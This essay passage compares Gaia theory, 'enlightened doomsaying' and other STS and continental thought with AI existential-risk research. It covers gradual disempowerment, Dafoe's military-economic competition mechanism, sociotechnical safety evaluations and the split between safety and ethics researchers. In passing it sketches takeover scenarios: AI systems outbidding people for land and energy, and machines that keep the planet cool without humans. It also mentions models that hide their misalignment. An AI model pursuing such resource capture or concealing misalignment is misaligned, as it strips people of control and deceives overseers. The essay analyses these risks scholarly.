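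Stengers took up the name Gaia in *In Catastrophic Times*, published in English in 2015. She suspects that Lovelock overstated how stable the planet is. Her Gaia is touchy, and may respond disproportionately to what people have done to the climate. Stengers does not see this response as revenge, because her Gaia asks nothing of people and does not care who is guilty. Nor is Gaia itself in danger, since microbes would survive a warming that wiped out many other species. Stengers calls this an intrusion because Gaia forces a question on people but has no interest in their answer.

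Latour credits Stengers with the idea, which he developed in lectures at Edinburgh. Latour (2013), in *First of the Gifford Lectures given by Bruno Latour in Edinburgh*, said that the Earth had been scenery for human history and was now becoming its principal actor. This was a natural step for him, since he had long treated things as actants. Latour (2017), in *Facing Gaia*, the book based on the lectures, calls the new situation the "New Climate Regime", in which politics has to include what people used to leave to nature.

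Latour denies that Gaia is a single whole. In *Gaia is not a Figure of Totality*, he reads Lovelock and Margulis as describing "connectivity without holism", meaning that organisms alter one another's surroundings but nothing manages the result. So nobody can claim to see the Earth from outside and speak for all of it. As an example of a better way to speak, Latour offers Charles Keeling, who spent forty years measuring carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano and had to fight government agencies and oil lobbyists to keep his instruments. Latour thinks that scientists become more credible when they show the equipment and institutions they depend on. AI safety researchers could do the same by publishing how they tested a model along with their warning about it.

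### Worlds that have already ended

The Brazilian philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro wrote a book on how people imagine the end of the world. A review, *Humans and Terrans at the Ends of the World*, describes how they read Heidegger and Hegel alongside films, novels and the thought of indigenous peoples. In *Is There Any World to Come?* (2015), an extract from the book, they distinguish a "world without us", which continues after humans have died out, from an "us without world", in which some form of humanity outlives its world. Human extinction caused by AI would leave a "world without us". If people survived but permanently lost control of their future, the result might be closer to an "us without world".

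In many Amazonian myths, people existed before anything else. The Yawanawa of the western Amazon tell such a myth. The Aikewara, at the other end of the Amazon, say that tortoises were also there from the start. In myths of this kind, most of the first people turned into animals, plants, rivers or stars, and today's humans descend from those who did not change. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro point out that this reverses the story of the technological singularity, in which humans, who were once animals, will become machines. The comparison shows that the singularity belongs to one particular way of imagining the human species, though it does not bear on whether AI is dangerous.

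In *Anthropocene dreams*, Bacevic values the book for including people whose world has already ended. In the Americas, for example, disease, war and forced labour killed most of the inhabitants in the century or so after Columbus arrived. The British scientists Simon Lewis and Mark Maslin proposed 1610 as the start of the Anthropocene, partly because forests had grown back over the dead people's farmland and carbon dioxide in the air had fallen to a low point.

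According to Electra, Danowski and Viveiros de Castro insist that the end of the Western capitalist world would not be the end of everything. Latour quotes the Yanomami shaman Davi Kopenawa, who says that white people are not yet afraid of being crushed by the falling sky, but may one day fear it as much as his own people do.

### Treating the catastrophe as certain

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who has taught in Paris and at Stanford, is closer than the others to the study of existential risk. His 2005 paper *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* starts with the astronomer Martin Rees, who by Dupuy's account gave humanity no better than an even chance of surviving the century. Rees later helped found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. Dupuy also cites the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology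 might endanger the species.

Dupuy attacks the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of scientific certainty must not delay measures against grave and irreversible harm. In his view, governments often know enough to act but cannot believe what they know, a problem the rule does not address. The philosopher Henri Bergson recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible, and that when it came he was struck by how easily it had become real. If people believe in a catastrophe only after it has happened, they cannot act in time to prevent it.

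Dupuy's remedy is "enlightened doomsaying", in which people imagine themselves living after the catastrophe, treat it as a fixed part of the future, and look back from there at what they are doing now. Dupuy illustrates this in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* with a parable by the German philosopher Günther Anders. Noah, tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds, puts on mourning clothes and goes into the city. When people ask who has died, he tells them they have. They ask when, and he says "Tomorrow". That evening a carpenter comes to Noah's workshop and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false".

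Latour also quotes Anders's remark that "we are apocalypticians only in order to be wrong". He asks whether people place themselves before, during or after the apocalypse, and argues that only those who place themselves in the middle of it will act. People who think it is still to come can ignore it, and people who think they have already survived it will not heed warnings.

### Five points of comparison

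In 2013 Bostrom defined an existential risk as a danger that "Earth-originating intelligent life" will die out too early or permanently lose most of its chance of a desirable future. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, presents this definition alongside Ord's, which concerns humanity's potential. By either definition, a war that killed billions would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could eventually rebuild.

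| | Gaia and enlightened doomsaying | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| What is lost | Particular worlds, made up of people, other species, land and ways of living; for Dupuy, also the meaning of human history | The long-term potential of humanity or of intelligent life |
| Who "we" are | Peoples with different interests, some of whom harmed the others; for Dupuy, humanity as a whole | Humanity as a whole, including people not yet born |
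| Event or process | A process that has begun and that some peoples have already been through; for Dupuy, a future event to be treated as fixed | For Ord, a single decisive event; Bostrom also allowed for slow decline |
| Role of probability | Small; Dupuy argues that it misleads people | Central to comparing dangers and setting priorities |
| What follows for action | Slow down, take sides and join particular struggles; for Dupuy, act as if the catastrophe were certain | Lower the chance of catastrophe through research, technology and policy |

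Much of the disagreement about loss depends on the word "world". In *Indigenous worlds and planetary futures*, Szerszynski notes that if "world" means the planet, it is four and a half billion years old and will probably last about another five billion. He thinks this leaves out most of what the word can mean. If loggers clear a forest people's land and the people move to a city, they may all survive, but they have lost a world in the sense Danowski and Viveiros de Castro intend. Under Ord's definition, this loss would count only as far as it reduces what humanity as a whole can become.

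Dupuy also gives a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on the number of people who might live in the future. He doubts that anyone can care personally about the happiness of anonymous people who may never exist. But he argues that if human history ended through our own actions, everything people had done before would also lose its meaning. This argument could be useful to AI safety researchers, because critics often assume that anyone who worries about extinction must be a longtermist.

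Stengers is wary of anyone who claims to speak for humanity or the planet. Lovelock once suggested that the Earth could comfortably support about 500 million people. Stengers calls that kind of calculation murderous, because it turns billions of people into a surplus. Neither Bostrom's nor Ord's definition requires such a conclusion. But anyone who adds up gains and losses for the whole species has to decide what counts as a gain, and the people affected may disagree.

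Dupuy argues against relying on probability by comparing two kinds of gamble. If two-thirds of the balls in an urn are black, betting on black is right even if the ball drawn is white. But people blame a drunk driver far more if he kills a child than if he meets nobody, though he took the same risk. Dupuy thinks later generations will judge humanity's gamble with technology as we judge the driver. He may be right about blame, but someone deciding whether to drive still needs to know how likely an accident is and how bad it could be.

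He has a better argument about ecosystems, which can absorb damage for a long time and then suddenly collapse, as Daisyworld does. Past data gives little warning of such a collapse, so any estimate of its probability is likely to be poor. Kasirzadeh similarly notes that the data on unprecedented dangers may be scarce or unreliable. But governments have to divide limited money between climate change, pandemics and AI, and they would have no way to choose if they treated all three catastrophes as certain.

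The two approaches also lead to different kinds of action. Stengers admires the Europeans who opposed genetically modified crops. When citizens got the chance to question experts, they asked who would monitor the crops, for how long, and at whose expense. She wants innovators to start small and go slowly enough to be able to reverse their decisions, which is close to Collingridge's advice. She adds that people cannot refuse Gaia as they could the crops. AI is more like the crops, because companies build it and governments could still stop them, so her account of that opposition is more relevant to AI than her account of Gaia.

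### Whether talk of extinction hides catastrophes already suffered

e-flux's *Look Above, the Sky is Falling* criticises the "modern arrogance" of assuming that "our apocalypse must be universal", when the world has already ended for many others. Applied to AI, the objection is that people who call extinction the worst thing that could happen make light of conquest and genocide, or forget them.

One reply is that a person can mourn the destruction of Amazonian peoples and also want to prevent human extinction, which would kill the descendants of those who survived colonisation as well. Extinction also differs from every earlier catastrophe because nobody would be left to recover, rebuild or seek justice. Kopenawa can defend his people's land and tell outsiders what they have done to it because some of the Yanomami are still alive.

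The reply works against anyone who thinks past catastrophes are a reason to ignore future ones, but it is less effective against a narrower complaint about the word "recovery". Danowski and Viveiros de Castro illustrate their extract with an eighteenth-century drawing of two masked men from the Jurupixuna, an Amazonian people who no longer exist. Under a definition based only on humanity's potential, their end counts as a setback from which humanity recovered, even though the Jurupixuna did not. Existential risk researchers can keep their definition, which marks a real difference, without implying that everything outside it is minor.

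Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from colonised peoples is an empirical question. It would be unfair to assume that people who do not worry about AI think more about peoples such as the Jurupixuna than those who do.

### When a prophecy of doom succeeds

Enlightened doomsaying seems to defeat itself. If Noah persuades everyone that the flood is certain, they build an ark and survive, so he was wrong. If people expect this, they have no reason to believe him. *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, a review of Dupuy's book on the subject, quotes Dupuy as wanting people to predict catastrophes "so that they will not come true".

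The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Dupuy quotes, thought it would be unjust to mock alarmists when a disaster failed to happen, because their warnings may have helped prevent it. This defends the alarmists, but it doesn't resolve the inconsistency of a prophecy that becomes false if people heed it and avert the disaster.

Dupuy's own answer begins with French economic planning after the Second World War. The planners wanted a picture of the future attractive enough that people would want it and credible enough that they would bring it about. Their forecast took into account its own effect on what people did. Dupuy looks for a forecast of catastrophe that does the same. It must be frightening and credible enough to make people prevent the catastrophe, "barring an accident". He gives the accident a very small probability, ε, so prevention works with probability 1 − ε. Prevention depends on ε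 being greater than zero, because if people could be sure of avoiding the catastrophe, it would no longer be part of the future and would stop frightening them.

Forecasters can account for the effect of their own forecasts without any special theory of time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disaster has a 50 percent chance of happening if nobody gives a warning. Warnings make people more careful, so each percentage point of announced risk lowers the real risk by 1.5 points, until it reaches zero. A forecaster who announces that the disaster is certain will prevent it and turn out to be wrong. One who announces a 20 percent chance will lower the real chance by 30 points, to 20 percent, and will be right. The exaggerated forecast does more good this time, which explains its appeal, but people may not believe the next one.

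Dupuy would reject this version because he thinks there is only one future, which is partly undetermined and contains the catastrophe as an accident. He compares this future to a quantum system in two states at once, so for him ε is not the chance that one possible future happens instead of another. Readers who do not share this view of time will take him to mean only that a catastrophe is possible but very unlikely, a kind of warning he thinks people ignore. His answer makes the prophecy consistent by giving up much of the certainty that was supposed to make it persuasive.

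An ordinary warning avoids the problem more simply, by describing what will happen if nobody acts. Dupuy objects that such warnings leave people unmoved. Researchers could test this by giving one group an ordinary warning and another a description of the disaster as if it had already happened.

The method also fits AI less well than it fits the climate. Dupuy's claim that "there is no uncertainty here, or very little" is reasonable when applied to whether the planet is warming, but experts on AI disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely. Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, put the probability of a catastrophe at more than 10 percent, so he would be misleading people if he told them it was certain.

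### Gradual catastrophes

Ord wrote that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", which seems to rule out a slow decline. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view of AI risk and proposes an "accumulative" alternative, in which harms such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses could each be limited but together wear down the institutions that help a society recover. A modest shock might then start a chain of failures that nobody could reverse. Kasirzadeh's argument has the same form as Dupuy's account of ecosystems.

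Kasirzadeh hopes the accumulative view will help reconcile AI ethics with AI safety, because the harms that ethics researchers study may also be the early stages of an existential catastrophe. The suggestion is promising, but it needs evidence that these harms build up faster than societies repair them. Kasirzadeh does not say how much damage would be critical, which makes it hard to know what would count against the hypothesis.

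*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a decline that does not require a sudden catastrophe at the end. It starts from the fact that economies and states have always depended on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and about 60 percent of national income pays for labour. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, so both have reasons to give people some of what they want. If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply, those reasons weaken. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't, and the winners use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

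People could lose influence in this way even as they grew richer. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy, and people could no longer afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this, and that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough.

The process Kulveit and colleagues describe is the closest AI safety research comes to Stengers. It does not require any AI system to want power, just as Gaia wants nothing from the people whose lives she upends. Stengers also writes that capitalism neither panics nor hesitates in the face of the climate crisis because it is not equipped to. Kulveit and colleagues explain much more precisely than she does how such a system could harm people without anyone intending it. Bostrom had also included slow disasters in 2002, when he listed "whimpers" among the existential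 risks. The difference between an event and a process therefore does not separate the two traditions as neatly as Ord's remark suggests.

Kulveit and colleagues say that the protection people get from being needed is hard to notice because "we have never seen its absence". Danowski and Viveiros de Castro could add that some colonised peoples have seen something like that absence. Where settlers wanted land and had little use for the inhabitants' labour, the inhabitants had very little to bargain with. Historians could compare such cases with places where colonisers depended on local workers. If that dependence made no difference to how colonisers treated people, the argument for gradual disempowerment would be weaker.

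*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) uses ideas from STS to criticise both accounts. Jedlička argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would limit it, because people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and fight. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and in recent years American screenwriters have gone on strike and protesters on hunger strike over AI. He expects a conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people it has pushed aside. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, which makes a uniform global decline less likely.

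Jedlička is right that the two accounts say little about conflict. But Kulveit and colleagues do explain why people might not notice the danger and stop it: companies would use their economic power to weaken political resistance. The textile workers are an awkward example for Jedlička, since they lost and the machines stayed. He admits that the direct effects of their revolt were often short-lived, and that society might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt began. His argument suggests that disempowerment would be less smooth, but not necessarily less likely.

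Jedlička also describes a "social singularity", the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI changes society so much that it redirects AI development. People might then prevent the breakthrough they expected. This is the self-defeating prophecy that troubles Dupuy, and Jedlička also calls it paradoxical. But he treats a forecast as one more cause of what happens, as the sociology of expectations had done, so he does not need a new theory of time to explain it.

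### Lovelock's *Novacene*

Lovelock himself eventually connected Gaia with advanced AI. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that the Anthropocene would give way to an age of machines that think thousands of times faster than people. He was fairly optimistic about this because he expected the machines to protect living things, which help to keep the Earth cool, as both machines and people need it to be. He thought the machines might regard humans much as humans regard plants.

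AI safety researchers would recognise the reasoning, because they too argue that a system will try to keep whatever it needs to reach its goals, but they would draw a darker conclusion. To keep the planet cool, machines might need forests and ocean algae, or they might find it easier to shade the Earth from space, and neither method requires human beings. Kulveit and colleagues' warning about land and energy also applies, since machines could keep the planet cool and still take the resources people live on.

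If people died out and Lovelock's machines flourished, this might not count as an existential catastrophe under either Bostrom's or Ord's definition, provided the machines were of the right kind and went on to a desirable future. Bostrom's definition covers intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include the machines. Ord's definition refers to humanity, but in *The Precipice* (2020) he explains that the word should include any new moral agents that people give rise to, so the machines might qualify there too.

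## What AI safety and governance researchers took from STS

Kulveit and colleagues warned in 2025 that competition could lead humanity to an outcome nobody had chosen. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, had published a more general version of this idea ten years earlier in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, a leading STS journal. He later became the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. His career is the clearest case of someone bringing an argument from STS into AI safety, although he developed that argument largely in opposition to STS.

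### From Cornell to Google DeepMind

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and that society has to adapt. In *On Technological Determinism*, Dafoe reviewed how scholars used the term in 60 references, the 20 highest-ranked Google Scholar results from each of three leading STS journals. He concluded that it was mainly critics who used the term, and that they used it to dismiss certain claims without examining them. Google Scholar tends to rank much-cited work first, so his sample probably represents the field's best-known writing better than its everyday work.

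Dafoe had met this dismissal himself. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled starting his doctorate in a prominent technology studies department at Cornell, where he wanted to explain very long-term trends such as the steady growth of computing power. As he remembers it, the department told him that this was determinism and that nobody serious believed in it.

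He came to think that scholars' conclusions depended on their methods. Those who study a few people closely find choices and accidents, while those who study centuries find patterns that no single choice explains. He imagines someone noticing that the tides follow the Moon before anyone knows how the Moon could move water. Experts on wind and waves would be wrong to dismiss the pattern but could fairly ask for a mechanism.

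Dafoe's mechanism is selection by military and economic competition. A group can ignore a new technology as long as its rivals do. Once a rival gains an advantage from it, the group has to adopt it or lose resources to that rival. Historians had argued against determinism that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". His example is Japan, whose rulers suppressed firearms for about two centuries. In 1853 an American fleet arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded trade, and Japan soon set out to learn all it could about Western industry. Dafoe looked for a clear case and admits that few others are as clear, so Japan is more an illustration of his mechanism than a test of it.

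The interview also shows how the older philosophy of technology reached an AI company's safety team. Dafoe discusses Ellul and describes Japan as having gone against the demands of "la technique". Dafoe keeps Ellul's idea that people choose under pressure but attributes the pressure to rival groups, which makes the claim easier to test. STS scholars contributed to this improvement by objecting that a close look at history shows people making decisions, never "technology" doing anything. Dafoe's mechanism answers that objection.

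### Whether Dafoe still uses the mechanism

In *AI Governance*, a chapter of an Oxford handbook, Dafoe (2022) applies much the same mechanism to AI and calls it "value erosion". Whenever people must choose between something they value and an advantage in a high-stakes contest, competition pushes them to give up what they value. A company might give up safety, and a country might give up privacy or equality. One objection is that welfare has risen during two centuries of competition. Dafoe answers that people may have prospered because industry and governments needed them. Kulveit and colleagues later built their argument about AI on this point.

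Dafoe estimates how much risk rivals might accept using a game theory model in which two sides keep raising the stakes until one gives up. In a typical version, each side spends on average a third of what the prize is worth to it. A government that wanted to win the AI race as much as to avoid a nuclear war would therefore accept up to a 33 percent chance of such a war. Dafoe adds that real leaders might accept more risk out of pride or overconfidence.

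None of this arithmetic came from STS. When discussing value erosion, Dafoe credits similar ideas to Bostrom, Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson, and names no STS scholar. The mechanism is important to his thinking about AI, but others had reached something like it without studying at Cornell.

AI companies need products that do as they are told, so the market already rewards some alignment research. Safety-minded researchers developed the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, but Dafoe suggests that companies might otherwise have developed it about two years later. He therefore wants safety researchers to look for problems that the market would not solve in time, such as models that hide their misalignment.

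Dafoe has also replied to a common STS criticism of AI companies, that people who talk about AGI as inevitable deprive citizens of the chance to imagine alternatives. He answers that anyone trying to change history needs to know what is hard to change, or they will waste their effort. His career suggests that he accepts part of the critics' case. He joined DeepMind to advise its leaders because he thinks that at pivotal moments a great deal depends on who is present when decisions are made.

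At least one STS scholar, Dotson (2015), used Dafoe's article for a different purpose, citing it for the social processes that lead people to believe certain technologies are unavoidable. Dafoe had argued that competition sometimes does make technologies unavoidable. One citation is slight evidence about the field, but it shows how easily a claim about the world can become a claim about what people believe.

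### Miles Brundage at OpenAI

Miles Brundage, who also worked at Dafoe's centre, had more conventional training in the field. He earned his doctorate in Arizona State University's programme on the human and social dimensions of science and technology, with a dissertation on the responsible governance of AI. He worked on policy at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024.

Brundage, whose training included responsible innovation, helped write OpenAI's 2019 report on releasing GPT-2 in stages. This policy resembles Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct. Someone at OpenAI therefore knew the ideas, but it is unclear whether they affected the decision. The report had many other contributors, and a company worried about misuse could have thought of releasing the smallest model first without any theory.

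The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues lists Brundage and Dafoe among its informal reviewers, along with Roel Dobbe, who has worked on applying STS to the safety of AI systems. People with this background therefore have some access to official assessments of AI risk, though the list does not show what the reviewers changed.

### What "sociotechnical" adds to a safety test

Safety researchers probably use "sociotechnical" more readily than any other STS word, but it did not originate in STS, so its use alone is poor evidence that someone has read STS. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London used it in the 1950s to describe British coal mines, where new machinery had broken up the miners' teams. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* notes that sociotechnical approaches have a long history in safety engineering. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*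 likewise connects the sociotechnical view of safety in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with conventional safety science.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the word "sociotechnical" a definite use by proposing three layers of testing. For misinformation, a capability test checks whether a model produces false statements, a human interaction test checks whether its users come to believe them, and a systemic impact evaluation looks for wider effects, such as a loss of trust in public media. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about why people label the same text differently, repeats the framework and stresses that capability tests give early warning of harm but are not enough to establish it.

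STS reached this framework through research on fairness. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2019 article by Andrew Selbst and others, who drew openly on STS, for the view that AI systems need both people and machines to work as intended. The idea that a technology's effects depend on its setting survives in the framework as an instruction to test more than the model, so it has some practical use. But an engineer trained in aviation safety might have given the same instruction, because a cockpit that passes every test on the ground can still confuse its pilots.

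*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) draws on STS more explicitly. Its central claim, which comes from STS, is that every technological system is political, so citizens must keep taking part in decisions about a system to keep it safe for everyone it affects. The paper proposes channels through which people can object before, during and after developers commit themselves to particular values. This proposal depends on the STS claim, because without that claim there would be little reason to let outsiders reopen a decision that engineers had already made. Companies would also find it harder to adopt than an extra test, because they would have to give up some control.

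In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science policy office, argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both the present and the potential dangers of AI. They observed that governments and companies were turning to AI safety for answers while companies cut the teams dealing with harm from existing systems. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar explains that a sociotechnical approach places the risks of a technical system within the larger social and technical systems it belongs to. This gives researchers a general direction but does not yet specify which studies to do.

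It was fairly successful as an invitation. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a two-day meeting in November 2023 at which AI safety researchers talked with researchers on fairness, accountability and transparency. According to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Lazar and other participants planned further events to build a subfield of sociotechnical AI safety. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* cites Lazar and Nelson when it proposes projects that people with different priorities could agree on. People can also reach a similar position without using the word "sociotechnical". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that all efforts to prevent harm from AI should be judged on their merits, including work on bias and privacy that people have often treated as marginal to safety.

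Johnson's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, goes further than any of these in using a philosophical idea to design a test. During a year's internship in AI ethics at Google Research, Johnson developed a benchmark that asks a language model questions from the World Values Survey, which surveys people in many countries about their values. She starts from the view that measuring something helps to create it, which is close to the STS idea of performativity. When she asked Google's PaLM model how important religion was in its life, and then how unimportant it was, the answers differed. She therefore used sets of differently worded prompts and compared the model's spread of answers with each country's. On whether people would object to homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands.

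Johnson's premise shaped the test itself, so she borrowed more than a word. She also draws on enactivism, an approach to the mind that grew partly out of Merleau-Ponty's phenomenology. Survey researchers, however, have long varied the wording of questions for practical reasons, without relying on this philosophy. Johnson has published the benchmark only in her thesis, so there is no sign yet that Google's safety teams use it.

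### Habermas without STS

AI researchers can also draw on continental philosophy without going through STS. Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of the Frankfurt School, held that anyone who makes a serious assertion implies that it is true, that they are sincere, and that it is right by the norms of the situation. In *Talking existential risk into being* (2024), Salla Westerstrand, Rauli Westerstrand and Jani Koskinen applied these standards to the argument that AI threatens human existence and found that it fell short on all three. Judging whether the argument is true is a first-order assessment, which researchers following methodological symmetry would avoid.

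Bristow and colleagues cite this article, and so do Bengio and colleagues in their 2026 report. It appears beside works on expert disagreement about existential risk in the report's reference list, so Bengio and colleagues probably cite it to show that such disagreement exists. The citation gives the critics some recognition in an official assessment, but any well-argued sceptical article would have served this purpose, whether or not it used Habermas.

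Google DeepMind has named a system after Habermas. The Habermas Machine, which Dafoe describes in his interview, summarises what a group of people think about a policy and drafts a statement they could all accept. Its statements did better than those written by people employed to do the same job. The system's purpose comes from Habermas's idea that citizens should settle public questions by reasoning together, but he wanted participants to persuade one another, whereas here a language model finds wording they agree on.

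### How separate the research networks are

These examples involve only a few people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the larger pattern by mapping who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics. Only 609 of these contained keywords from both fields. The map covers the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the 6,442 papers.

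Of these collaborations, 83.1 percent were between authors on the same side of the divide. By Roytburg and Miller's figures, only about 51 percent would have been if authors had chosen partners without regard to side. The links between the two sides were also fragile. Just 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of these links, and removing the 200 best-connected authors raised the share of same-side collaborations to 89.7 percent.

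The division is real, but the headline figure of 83.1 percent may exaggerate it. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5 percent were with other safety researchers, and the corresponding figure for ethics was 68.2 percent. These numbers fit the overall figure only if every author counted belongs to one side or the other. Yet 51 percent of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have left these people out or assigned each of them to a side. They also don't compare safety and ethics with other neighbouring fields, whose researchers may collaborate with each other just as rarely.

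Roytburg and Miller included no STS journals. They measured how far safety researchers are from AI ethics, a field STS influenced, and the distance to STS itself may well be greater. They also left out preprints, so they may have missed some collaborations between safety and ethics researchers, as well as many within AI safety.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 AI ethics papers from two conferences with those of 1,780 AI safety papers drawn from an earlier review, 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. The ethics papers concentrated on injustice and tangible harm, while the safety papers focused on anticipating risks from what AI systems can do. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Reproducibility could concern researchers in almost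 any science, so this shared ground is less substantial than it sounds.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also distinguish four ways the fields deal with each other: they attack each other, refuse to engage, work side by side without real discussion, or look for problems to solve together while staying open about their differences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend the last, and warn that researchers who merely share a conference may reinvent each other's concepts or mention the other side's concerns only for show. Researchers could easily use the word "sociotechnical" just for show.

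For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people working on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 about what they thought of human research. The term here includes controlled experiments and surveys as well as the interviews and fieldwork common in STS. Researchers in all groups agreed that human research was valuable, but technical researchers tended to value it less and to collaborate less across disciplines. Many of the obstacles to doing it were practical, such as a lack of time, money and participants. Some technical researchers criticized tests that reduce harm to one number, and one interviewee complained that "people have this obsession with a single metric".

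Only 32 of those surveyed did mainly technical work. Bo and colleagues recruited most participants through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so the technical researchers in the survey were probably more open to other disciplines than most technical researchers are. The difference may be larger across the whole field.

Bo and colleagues give a good example of why engineers should care. Developers of explainable AI assumed that people would work better with a system that explained its answers. Studies of users then found that explanations could make people rely on the system too much and make worse decisions, which testing the software alone could not have revealed.

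The same few people appear repeatedly in this work, which fits Roytburg and Miller's finding that a handful of people connect the two sides. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the comparison of the two fields, is also in the writing group for Bengio and colleagues' report. Shalaleh Rismani, one of Bo's co-authors, is a core writer of the report.

### A political quarrel or a difference of method

One explanation for the distance is that STS scholars joined one side of a quarrel over attention and funding. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) shows how strong the quarrel had become. In November 2023, Vice-President Kamala Harris said that governments must address harm to individuals and communities as well as threats to humanity. Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, objected that her speech still tied policy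 to "safe AI". His objection rested on a familiar complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument", that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm. Safety researchers who hear this may assume that STS scholars want their work to stop, and see little reason to read further.

Another explanation is that safety researchers took only what suited the methods they already had. Roytburg and Miller use the term "scoping argument" for a related complaint, that an engineer can agree that a system should be just and still not know what to change in the model or its training. Selection by fit with existing methods would explain why safety researchers largely adopted ideas such as a new layer of tests or a mechanism that fits into game theory, and left methodological symmetry and sociotechnical imaginaries alone.

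The order of events suggests that differences over method, more than politics, limited what safety researchers took from STS. Dafoe began disagreeing with his department at Cornell about how to study history years before the public quarrel over AI risk. Collingridge's dilemma belongs to neither side of that quarrel, yet most safety writers who cite it use only its outline. Bengio and colleagues describe a very similar "evidence dilemma" in their summary without mentioning Collingridge there. If politics were the main obstacle, safety researchers should have made more use of ideas as neutral as his.

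Bo and colleagues' survey also supports this. The technical researchers were less enthusiastic about human research in general, including experiments with no connection to critical theory. The complaint on LessWrong about Ahmed and colleagues' article was that it was hard to follow, not that it was biased. The quarrel has probably made matters worse since 2023 by giving people a reason not to learn unfamiliar methods, but it cannot explain a difference that already existed.

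STS scholars have been similarly selective. Dotson used the parts of Dafoe's work that concern belief, and the *Thesis Eleven* article borrowed the term "power-seeking" from safety researchers but left out the planning that made it important to them. Researchers in both fields took what they could use without learning the other field's methods.

This kind of borrowing leaves some questions unstudied. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared research problems rather than communities, because studying the communities would require anthropological or sociological work. They call such work extremely important but leave it to others. It would mean spending months with both groups to learn what each accepts as evidence, much as Knorr Cetina did with physicists and biologists.
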